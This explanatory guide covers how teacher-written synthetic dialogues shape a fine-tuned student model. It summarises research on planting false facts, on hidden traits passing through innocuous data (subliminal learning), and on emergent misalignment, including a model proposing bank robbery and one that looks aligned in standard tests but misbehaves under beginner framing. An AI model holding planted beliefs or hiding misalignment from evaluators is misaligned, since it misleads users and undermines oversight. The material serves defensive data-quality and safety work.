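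Fixing the source has drawbacks too. A new prompt can change every dialogue, including the good ones, and the new versions will contain new random errors. Regenerating the data can also overwrite corrections that people made by hand. A developer should change the entry or prompt when the same mistake appears in several dialogues, and edit by hand when a mistake seems to be isolated. After regenerating anything, the developer should check a fresh sample.

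This approach works only if the developer can trace each dialogue back to its source. For every dialogue, they need to keep:

- the identifier and version of each entry it uses, with the original source and its date;
- the exact text and prompt that the teacher received;
- the name, version and settings of the teacher model;
- the teacher's original output, before any edits;
- the results of the checks, the reviewer's decision and reason, and any corrected text.

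Suppose an expert finds that the entry on Peru lists a former president as the current one. If the developer has recorded which entry each dialogue used, they can find and regenerate every affected dialogue. Otherwise, they might search for "Humala" and miss a dialogue that mentions only "the president" and his party. Keeping the teacher's original output also helps when a reviewer finds a strange error, because they can check whether the teacher or an earlier editor introduced it. If the provider has withdrawn the old teacher model, the developer will have to regenerate the dialogues with a new one, which may make different errors.

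### What individual dialogues can't show

Some problems are visible only across the whole dataset. A reviewer can approve every dialogue about hay fever without noticing that there are none about asthma. To find missing topics, the developer has to count the dialogues for each entry and compare the counts with what users are likely to ask.

Repetition is also hard to see. A reply that begins "I'm sorry you're having such a difficult time" may be fine on its own but tiresome if 10,000 others begin the same way. The 4,184 Wikipedia dialogues in *TalkFa* all have exactly six turns, and most are close to the average length of 82 tokens. A single six-turn dialogue looks normal, but a student trained only on these would have no examples of longer conversations. Software can quickly count common openings, lengths and sentence patterns.

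Overconfidence is also hard to spot when reviewing dialogues one at a time, because a firm answer to a clear question is appropriate. But if the assistant gives a firm answer in all 50,000 dialogues, the student model has no examples from which to learn to admit that it doesn't know. The developer can measure how often the assistant expresses doubt, asks for missing information or declines to answer, and then check whether it does so in the right cases.

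Reviewers can also miss problems that depend on the models as well as the text. The teacher may pass on hidden traits through dialogues that look ordinary. A reviewer also can't tell which facts are new to the student, though this can affect what the student learns from them. The developer has to question the student before training to find out.

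## Does the student learn the errors?

Whether a student repeats a falsehood from its training dialogues depends partly on how often it appears in them and partly on what the student had learned before fine-tuning. The templates for Hosen's study-abroad adviser produced questions about degrees that don't exist. The case is useful because Hosen looked for the student's errors in its training data.

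### An adviser trained on unchecked answers

Hosen had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 2,676 conversations and used 2,274 of them to fine-tune Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Software confirmed that all the conversations had the right format and that none were duplicates, but nobody checked whether they were factually correct.

Hosen then gave 50 prompts from the remaining conversations to the student and to the original Mistral model. A judge model from the Claude Sonnet family scored each answer with no indication of which model had written it. Hosen also used BERTScore, a measure based on embeddings, to compare the answers with Gemini's.

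| Measure | Original model | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Gemini's answers (BERTScore) | 0.098 | 0.161 |
| Accuracy, out of 3 | 2.14 | 1.74 |
| Helpfulness, out of 3 | 2.14 | 1.82 |
| Prompts on which the judge preferred it | 46% | 18% |

The judge had no preference on the other 36% of prompts. It gave the two models different accuracy scores on 18 prompts, and the original model scored higher on 16 of them. Hosen checked the most sensitive of the 18 against official sources, such as government and university websites, and confirmed four confident errors by the student. The original model made none on the same prompts.

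Hosen found an error of the same kind in the training data for each of the four.

| The student's error | Related error in the training data |
|---|---|
| International students in Australia can use Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months. | They may be able to use it after 12 months. |
| Stanford offers a "Bachelor of Medicine", with steps for applying. | Oxford offers a "Bachelor of Medicine", with entry requirements. (Its medical degree has a different name.) |
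| Several named scholarships, none of them known to exist, are open to Brazilians who want to study in Bangladesh. | Commonwealth Scholarships are open to Brazilians. (Brazil is not in the Commonwealth.) |
| Harvard Medical School requires all applicants to take the GRE, a general admissions test. | Harvard Medical School offers an "MS in Data Science", with invented entry requirements. |

The Medicare errors are very similar. International students generally can't use the scheme however long they stay, but both answers wrongly say that eligibility depends on length of stay. The Harvard errors are much less alike, sharing little beyond the school's name and invented requirements. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the student picked up kinds of error than that it memorised particular false statements.

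The count of four errors for the student and none for the original model also exaggerates the difference between them, because Hosen looked for errors mainly where the judge had already marked the student down. But the four errors are real, and the original model didn't avoid them by refusing to answer. It declined or hedged on only two of the 50 prompts, and the student did so on one.

Hosen estimated how common errors were in the training data by having the judge assess 40 random answers and checking disputed claims against outside sources. Eleven answers (27.5%) contained a clearly false or invented claim. Including less certain errors raised the total to 16 (40%). Because the sample was small, the true rate could be from 16% to 43% on the strict count and from 26% to 55% on the broader one. These figures also depend on a single judge model, and no person reviewed its verdicts.

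Gemini 1.0 Pro, a weak model by current standards, supplied every fact in these conversations from memory, without a knowledge base. The study therefore shows what can happen in the extreme case where nothing is verified. Dialogues written from a good knowledge base should contain far fewer errors.

### Why similarity can rise while accuracy falls

As in *ProKG-Dial*, the reference answers came from the same source as the training data, so the student could get a higher BERTScore by imitating Gemini's style or repeating its false claims.

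This is easy to see with F1, a simpler score based on word overlap. Suppose the reference answer is "International students are eligible for Medicare after 12 months."

| Answer | Words shared with the reference | F1 | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "International students are eligible for Medicare after six months." | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | No |
| "International students need Overseas Student Health Cover instead." | 2 of 8 | 0.24 | Yes |

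BERTScore penalises different wording less, but it tends to give a higher score to an answer that makes the same claim as the reference. If Hosen had reported only similarity scores, the fine-tuning would have looked like a success. A developer who splits one synthetic dataset into training and test sets will have the same problem unless someone verifies the test answers.

### The control that is missing

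The training data in Hosen's study contained enough errors to explain the student's errors, but they may not have been the only cause. Fine-tuning might have made the model less accurate even if every answer in the data had been true. The study also covers only one training run.

Hosen describes the test that could settle this but didn't run it. A developer would find the training answers closest to each test prompt and check whether they were true. If the student did worse than the original model only on prompts close to false answers, the false answers would be the cause. If it also did worse on prompts close to true answers, something else about the fine-tuning would also be making it worse.

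That second result is quite possible, because true answers can make a student less accurate too.

### True facts that are new to the student

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that includes the question "Where is Benedict located?" The correct answer is Hubbard County, but before training the model guessed places such as Louisiana and Texas. Fine-tuning on the correct answer teaches the model a true fact. It may also teach the model to name a specific place when it lacks the information, which would be harmful if it carried over to other questions.

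The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a Google model that is long out of date. They asked it each question many times and classified a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of question-answer pairs and tested it on questions about other facts.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all. The table shows how accuracy changed for three training sets of the same size.

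| Facts in the training set | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | Well-known facts, at the peak | Well-known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known to the model | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Known less reliably | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The damage is clearest in the bottom row. After learning a set of unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the easiest questions wrong, though it had reliably known the answers before training.

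For training sets that mixed known and unknown facts, a simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. For a training set that is half known and half unknown facts, the formula gives an accuracy of about 41% when the model has learned only the known half, and about 36% once it has learned the unknown half as well.

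Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training at the peak avoided most of the harm, as did removing the unknown facts. Neither remedy is much use to a developer with a knowledge base, because the unknown facts are usually the ones the student is supposed to learn.

The third remedy was to replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When trained on equal shares of known and unknown questions, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43.0% right at its peak. The replacement therefore reduced wrong answers from 57.0% of all test questions to about 22.4%, but it also reduced correct answers from 43.0% to about 36.3%.

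| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The model made far fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. That is probably a good trade-off for medical advice, where a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

### Later tests

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, had more control over which facts were new to the model. They invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on facts about some of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about these people. In some versions, they replaced all the facts of one type, such as universities, with facts about people who had not appeared in the earlier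 training.

This cut accuracy on that type of fact by more than half, even for people the model already knew. It also lowered accuracy on questions about the real world. The proportion of new facts within a type mattered more than their total number. If the training data contained no familiar universities, even a few new ones lowered accuracy severely. Keeping some familiar ones in the data made the decline much more gradual.

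Dang and colleagues also measured attention, which is how strongly a model draws on each earlier word when it predicts the next one. Training on new facts weakened attention to the person's name, so the model relied more on the rest of the question. Questions about different people's universities look much alike, so a model that gives the name too little weight can easily give the wrong answer.

Adding a small number of familiar facts near the end of training restored attention to names and prevented much of the harm. A developer could easily do the same. For example, if all the drug doses in a set of dialogues are new to the student, the developer can add dialogues about doses it already gives correctly and place some of them last.

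In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), accuracy rose as the training set grew from 60 examples to 240, then often fell as it grew further. With 1,920 examples, accuracy depended heavily on how well the model already knew the facts, and barely known facts were especially damaging. These figures are for short questions, so 240 isn't a recommended size for a set of dialogues, but they suggest comparing students trained on different amounts of data before assuming that more is better.

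Fine-tuning can still teach new facts. Gekhman and colleagues' model eventually learned every fact in its training set, and O'Neill and colleagues found that varied examples greatly reduce the loss of earlier facts. But a developer who tests the student only on the new entries will miss any such loss, so the test should also include questions that the student could answer before training.

### Training a model on its own answers

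Another way to avoid unfamiliar facts is to have the model write its own training answers. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for Beam, the company's open model with 501 billion parameters. When an answer should draw on the model's own knowledge, Reflection often used answers from earlier versions of Beam. For questions that needed live data or tools the model didn't have, Reflection removed answers in which the model guessed instead of stating that it lacked the information.

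Reflection also made a small set of examples to teach Beam when to decline. An earlier version answered each factual question 16 times at each of several levels of reasoning effort. Reflection then selected examples as follows:

- If the answers were a mixture of wrong ones and refusals, with refusals in the majority, it kept a refusal.
- If they were a mixture of right ones and refusals, with right answers in the majority, it kept a right answer.

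Refusals made up about two-thirds of this set. Reflection then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ on average, so it should answer only when $p$ is above 0.5. A developer who considers wrong answers more harmful could raise this threshold to 0.8 by raising the reward for declining to 0.8.

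Before this stage, Beam gave wrong answers at high effort to 41% of the questions it declined at low effort. Afterwards, the figure was 12%. Reflection notes that the training reduced wrong answers without increasing right ones, because it taught the model no new facts. Reflection doesn't report a comparison with answers from a different teacher, so the benefit of using earlier versions of Beam is plausible but unmeasured.

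This approach can supplement a knowledge base but can't replace it, because earlier versions of a student don't know what the knowledge base contains either. The developer can question the student about topics outside the knowledge base and use the results to write dialogues in which the assistant declines.

A model's own outputs can also contain falsehoods, and checking only the final answer may not remove them. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before answering. In its example, a model considers whether Mount Everest is in Arizona, rejects the idea and then answers the question correctly. Reinforcement learning then rewards the whole text, including the part about Arizona.

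The researchers collected false statements from the reasoning of six open models and tested the models with multiple-choice questions that offered these falsehoods as options. After training had rewarded a falsehood, the models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For falsehoods from questions outside the training data, the increase was only 0.17 points. The models learned a falsehood almost as well when they had immediately retracted it.

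The effect is small, and choosing a falsehood from a list differs from stating it unprompted. The models also learned from rewards rather than from a teacher's dialogues. Even so, a developer who trains a student on a teacher's reasoning should check that reasoning as well as the reply. It may also be wise to keep false starts such as "The dose is 10 mg. Sorry, I meant 5 mg" out of the assistant's lines.

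### How much noise a student can tolerate

Students can do surprisingly well after training on flawed data. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of wrong answers from 10% to 90%. A judge model then graded each student's answers to about 100 new questions in the same field. The table shows the share of answers the judge rated poor or dangerous when the wrong training answers were obviously wrong.

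| Wrong answers in the training data | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49% | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% | 56% | 41% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Original GPT-4o | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Students trained on data with a quarter of the answers wrong gave hardly any more bad answers than the original model. Subtle errors did less damage than obvious ones in most of these comparisons. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that training on 10% to 25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance.

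The share of health answers that the judge rated excellent fell from 92% for the original model to 42% for the student trained on 10% wrong answers. But Ouyang and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model on entirely correct answers, so this drop may have nothing to do with the errors. The training answers might have been shorter or plainer than GPT-4o's own. The researchers also looked at harmful behaviour outside the field of training, which is separate from learning false facts.

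GPT-4o had already learned a great deal about health and law, which probably made it less likely to learn the errors. If half of the training answers are right and agree with what a model has already learned, the model is probably more likely to favour them. A student learning the contents of a private database has no such prior knowledge.

Students can also learn a skill from examples with wrong answers. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), worked solutions written by a language model sometimes improved a small model's reasoning more than correct solutions written by people, even when the language model's final answers were wrong. Such a solution may contain many sound steps before it goes wrong. But accuracy fell steadily as the share of completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, rose from 25% to 100%.

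This tolerance means a developer needn't abandon a dataset because a few dialogues contain isolated slips. But a consistent error, the kind that Krestnikov's models were worse at rejecting, can go unnoticed in an average score. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the student could score 99% on a test of the entries and still give the wrong dose of one drug every time.

### False facts planted on purpose

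Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from Anthropic, tested the consistent kind of error directly in *Believe It or Not* by planting false facts in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They tested 24 false facts, usually one at a time. For each fact, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

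One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F (about 230 °C), when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The researchers checked whether the model would use the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model in several ways. In one test, they told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the false fact over four turns of conversation.

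The model kept supporting most of the planted facts when challenged. The warning about false training only slightly reduced how often it supported them, and in the debates it often defended them with details from the documents. Planted facts that contradict basic science held up less well. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text.

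The errors in a knowledge base are usually plausible, such as a wrong dose or an outdated admission rule, and little in the student's earlier training may contradict them. If the student has learned such an error, asking it "Are you sure?" probably won't expose the error.

However, the researchers planted these facts under ideal conditions. A false entry might lead to 20 short dialogues, not 40,000 documents with supporting detail, so the student may learn it less firmly. The researchers also found that varied documents planted a fact much more effectively than paraphrases of one text. Varied examples similarly worked better for O'Neill and colleagues' invented facts.

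A planted fact can also change a model's beliefs about other subjects. *what happens when you train models on false facts* measured this from the internal activity of two small models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs shifted as expected, but so did unrelated ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, though related ones didn't always shift much. A developer who fine-tunes a very small student should therefore test it on subjects that the dialogues don't cover.

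Models hold on to a false fact less firmly when it is only in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive prompt could make a model use a false fact in many tasks, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to strengthen this effect by training a model to accept whatever facts appeared in a marked part of its prompt. The training helped, but the model still gave way more readily under repeated challenges than models trained on documents about a single fact.

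### Looking facts up instead

That weaker hold is an advantage when a fact is wrong. It is also a reason to leave the facts in the knowledge base and have software look them up when a user asks a question. Dang and colleagues list this lookup among the common remedies for invented facts. Hosen recommends either checking the data before training or looking up authoritative sources at answer time, but tested neither.

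The main benefit is that errors are easy to correct. If an entry gives the wrong dose, the developer edits it, and the next answer can use the right one. If a student has learned the wrong dose from 20 dialogues, the developer has to find those dialogues, correct them and retrain the student. The system can also show the user which entry an answer came from, whereas a student that answers from memory can't reliably trace a fact to its source.

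Lookup can also fail. The search may return the wrong entry or none, and the model may still add to a correct entry or repeat a false one. If models readily abandon facts in the prompt when challenged, a persistent user might get a model to change a correct dose.

Training can reduce some of these problems. Reflection used two methods to train Beam to keep to the documents it was given. In one, a judge model checked whether the documents supported every claim in a reply. The other needed no judge, because software turned facts from a database into long documents and marked the answers against the database.

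Fine-tuning and lookup can therefore work together, as they did for Won and colleagues. The student can learn from the teacher's dialogues how to question a patient, explain an entry and say that the entry doesn't contain the answer. Doses, prices and admission rules can stay in the knowledge base. Ideally, the developer also keeps them out of the assistant's lines in training unless the entry is in the prompt, so that the student is less likely to memorise an old figure that conflicts with a corrected entry.

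## What else does the student take from the teacher?

A student trained on a teacher's dialogues also picks up the teacher's habits, such as writing replies of a certain length, sounding more or less confident, and refusing certain questions. Under some conditions it acquires preferences that nobody can find in the text. If enough of the dialogues give bad advice in one field, it may start giving harmful answers in others.

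### Style without the knowledge

In 2023, several teams reported that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA models on tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and answers. The table shows how closely LLaMA's replies resembled ChatGPT's. The last column compares two ChatGPT replies to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on a student's resemblance to ChatGPT.

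| Measure | LLaMA before training | LLaMA after training | Second ChatGPT reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's reply | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

A student can learn a confident style without learning the facts that would justify it. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the students' replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20% to 15% after this training. In one example, a student answered a technical question with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but all of the content was wrong.

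The students also became less toxic, because they copied ChatGPT's useful habit of declining questionable requests. A student could also copy an unhelpful habit from its teacher, such as sending every user with hay fever to a doctor even when the entry answers the question.

The paper's broader conclusion, that imitation adds little ability, now looks too strong. Gudibande and colleagues found an exception themselves when they trained the same LLaMA model on ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 short factual questions. Its score rose from 20% to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. Later students have also gained skills from targeted data, as Won and colleagues' student did in diagnosis. Dialogues about a single field resemble the targeted questions more than the broad mixture of chats. The warning about style still applies, though, since Hosen's study-abroad adviser also came to resemble its teacher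 while getting less accurate.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Length and tone are at least visible in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a student can also acquire a trait from text that has no apparent connection with it. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They prompted a model to love owls. This was the teacher.
2. The teacher wrote sequences of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
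3. Software discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format.
4. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, without the prompt about owls. This was the student.
5. They asked the student questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning. When the teacher gave malicious answers, students trained on its numbers gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

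Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits in the data by asking language models to classify the sequences, giving models labelled examples to learn from, and reading many sequences themselves. None of these methods worked reliably. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Cloud says that even the model that wrote the numbers could not match them to a trait better than chance. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects in the same article that the filters missed some meaningful references to the traits.

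Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed on its preferences to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. This counts against the explanation that the numbers contain ordinary references to owls, which should have influenced any model trained on them. The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student share a base model, meaning both began as the same model before any prompting or fine-tuning.

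### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any teacher output, whatever its topic, moves the student toward the teacher.

A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose a small change $\delta$ to the model's internal numbers gives the teacher its trait. On the training inputs, this changes the outputs by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each output is to each internal number. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's then moves the student by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. The overlap between that movement and the original change is

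$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, so learning to continue the teacher's number sequences also moves the student partly in the direction of the change that produced the trait. A student with a different starting point has a different $J$, so its movement need not be in the direction of $\delta$ at all.

In the owl experiment, however, only the teacher's prompt had changed, not its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed shift added to the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning on the teacher's number sequences gave the student a shift in nearly the same direction. When the researchers cancelled the teacher's shift while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the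 trait.

This also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly to the model never made it name the animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences from numbers. But the account is incomplete, because undoing the learned shift in a trained student removed over half of the effect, not all of it.

### Does it depend on low-rank training?

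Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original internal numbers unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additions. The rank sets how many independent directions those additions can use. Nief, Fu and colleagues (June 2026) reported in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the internal numbers (full fine-tuning).

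*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected this in November. The earlier comparison had used the same learning rate for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

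Subliminal learning is therefore not an artifact of LoRA, but it shows up most easily when LoRA is used on a modest dataset, which is how many small projects train. The 87% is close to a worst case because the researchers reported each student at the learning rate that produced the strongest trait.

Nief and colleagues also found that a student trained to like wolves mentioned them in 50% of answers when it had the same system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) as in training, but in 13% when the system prompt was empty. A developer who tests the student under different instructions from those used in training could miss a trait that users will see.

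### Teachers and students from different families

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much teacher and student need to have in common, using small models (mostly 160 million parameters) that differed in known ways. The table shows the number of training runs in which the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical gain in those runs.

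| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting numbers, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Neither starting numbers nor order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Model family, but not size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Neither family nor architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The teacher and student thus don't need to share a base model, but when they didn't, the effect was usually slight. Some of the strongest transfers between different models also came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability.

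Skills seem to follow the same pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student from the same base model became better at counting letters by training on those answers. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

A teacher's preferences pass to students from other model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Gemma 3 12B answered everyday requests in ways meant to convey a love of Catholicism, the United Kingdom or another subject. Filters removed every answer with a detectable reference to the subject, yet Qwen and OLMo students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference. Some traces of meaning had survived the filters. For example, when asked for the colour of joy, the teacher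 answered gold for Catholicism and cornflower blue for the United Kingdom.

A reader of the post gave Claude Opus 4.5 a thousand samples from each dataset, excluding the most obvious ones, and asked it to guess the hidden subject. It identified the United Kingdom and New York City and came close on Stalin, guessing Russia, but missed Catholicism and Ronald Reagan. These signals are faint but detectable. They also work differently from the number sequences, because gold and Catholicism are associated in the world and not just inside one model.

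### Dialogues written from a knowledge base

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports the closest experiment to rewriting a knowledge base. GPT-4.1 nano was prompted to love an animal, then paraphrased 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes, with instructions to be faithful to the original. A judge model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning, and a second judge would have rejected only about 2% of those that remained.

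Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, then trained on 10,000 of the paraphrases. Compared with a student whose teacher had no favourite, it named dolphins 19 percentage points more often when its teacher favoured them, and eagles 11 points more often when its teacher favoured those. The gains for elephants and wolves were under three points, and the result for owls could have been due to chance. When the teacher that favoured dolphins paraphrased insults about them, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

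Nearly all of these paraphrases would pass a check against the source. A training dialogue can therefore be faithful and factual and still transmit a trait from the teacher to the student, and checking its claims one by one will not reveal it.

Most knowledge-base projects may not have this problem. Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student and gave the teacher an artificial obsession. A more typical project uses a large proprietary teacher and a small open student from another company, and the evidence suggests that meaningless patterns transfer little between such models. None of these studies tested an ordinary teacher writing dialogues from a database.

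A student is more likely to pick up the teacher's preferences if its own base model writes the dialogues. Using a model with a different name doesn't rule this out, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed preferences to each other, probably because they came from the same earlier version.

An unrelated teacher is more likely to pass on its preferences through the meaning of what it writes. A dialogue gives it many more chances to express a preference than a number sequence does. When writing about hay fever, it might always recommend a medicine before suggesting ways to avoid pollen, or describe one drug more warmly than another. Even if each dialogue matched its entry, a student from any model family could learn the preference.

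Developers can look for this by counting what the teacher mentions first or leaves out across the dataset. They can also have an unrelated model rewrite the same entries, train a second student on the result, and compare the two students. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the teacher itself for unwanted traits and recording which model wrote each piece of data. Automatic tools may also help. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches for a prompt reflecting the trait hidden in a dataset. The method succeeded in experiments with planted traits, but those don't show how well it would find unknown ones.

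### From bad advice to bad behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on visibly bad answers in one narrow field can make it behave badly in unrelated ones, a surprising result that researchers call emergent misalignment. The first experiments used insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended them to advice.

Researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then gave the copies 44 prompts, most unrelated to the training. One copy trained on wrong advice about cars was asked for ways to make money quickly, and its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and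 counterfeiting money.

Every set of wrong advice had this kind of effect, and the sets of correct advice did not. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for developers, because reviewers tend to miss subtle errors.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters the model learned to imitate in its original training. They split GPT-4o's internal activity into features and found one that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. The model is more likely to give bad advice if it takes on a character who would give it, and such a character does other bad things too.

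Subliminal learning is a rival explanation, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. It is plausible because GPT-4o was both teacher and student, and the teacher was instructed to give wrong answers. However, OpenAI's o3-mini also became misaligned when reinforcement learning rewarded it for wrong answers, with no teacher's text to copy. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) also reproduced the effect in OLMo, Qwen and Llama models using OpenAI's datasets.

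In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice also gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of prompts outside those fields, respectively. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared the same content as chat and as code, and found that format alone can greatly change how strongly the training misaligns a model. Dialogues written from a knowledge base usually have the same question-and-advice form as the bad-advice datasets.

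### Uniformly bad data and occasional mistakes

In most of these experiments, every training answer was bad. Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while the threshold for code was 75%. The table shows the health results beside one from Paulo and colleagues, who trained OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice.

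| Training data | Bad answers | Share that is bad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-4o | 300 | 5% | No misalignment in the tests |
| Health, GPT-4o | 1,500 | 25% | Some misalignment |
| Careers, OLMo 3 7B | 295 | 100% | About as misaligned as with all 5,900 bad answers (45%) |

About 300 bad answers had a large effect when a model was trained on them alone, but no visible effect when they were mixed with 5,700 good ones. The comparison is rough because the models, fields and judges differ, but it suggests that the share of bad answers matters more than their number. If nearly all the training answers are sound, a model that took on a bad character would give most of them a lower probability, so training is unlikely to push it that way.

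The errors also differ in kind. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes misaligned advice as confidently endorsing something dangerous, such as stopping prescribed medication without asking a doctor. A faulty database entry is more likely to lead to an otherwise helpful reply that names a former president as the current one or gives a dose without units. The share of Hosen's training answers with a clearly false claim is close to the 25% for health, but most of the other advice in those answers may have been reasonable.

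An ordinary knowledge base with a few per cent of scattered mistakes is therefore unlikely to make a student broadly malicious. The main risk is still that the student learns those mistakes.

A student can pass tests even when bad training data has affected it. At 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, although the model's answers still passed. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on a mixture of good data and bad security advice looked well behaved in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the prompt had a beginner's framing. This happened more often as the share of bad advice rose. Developers should therefore phrase some questions like those in the training dialogues when they test the student outside its field.

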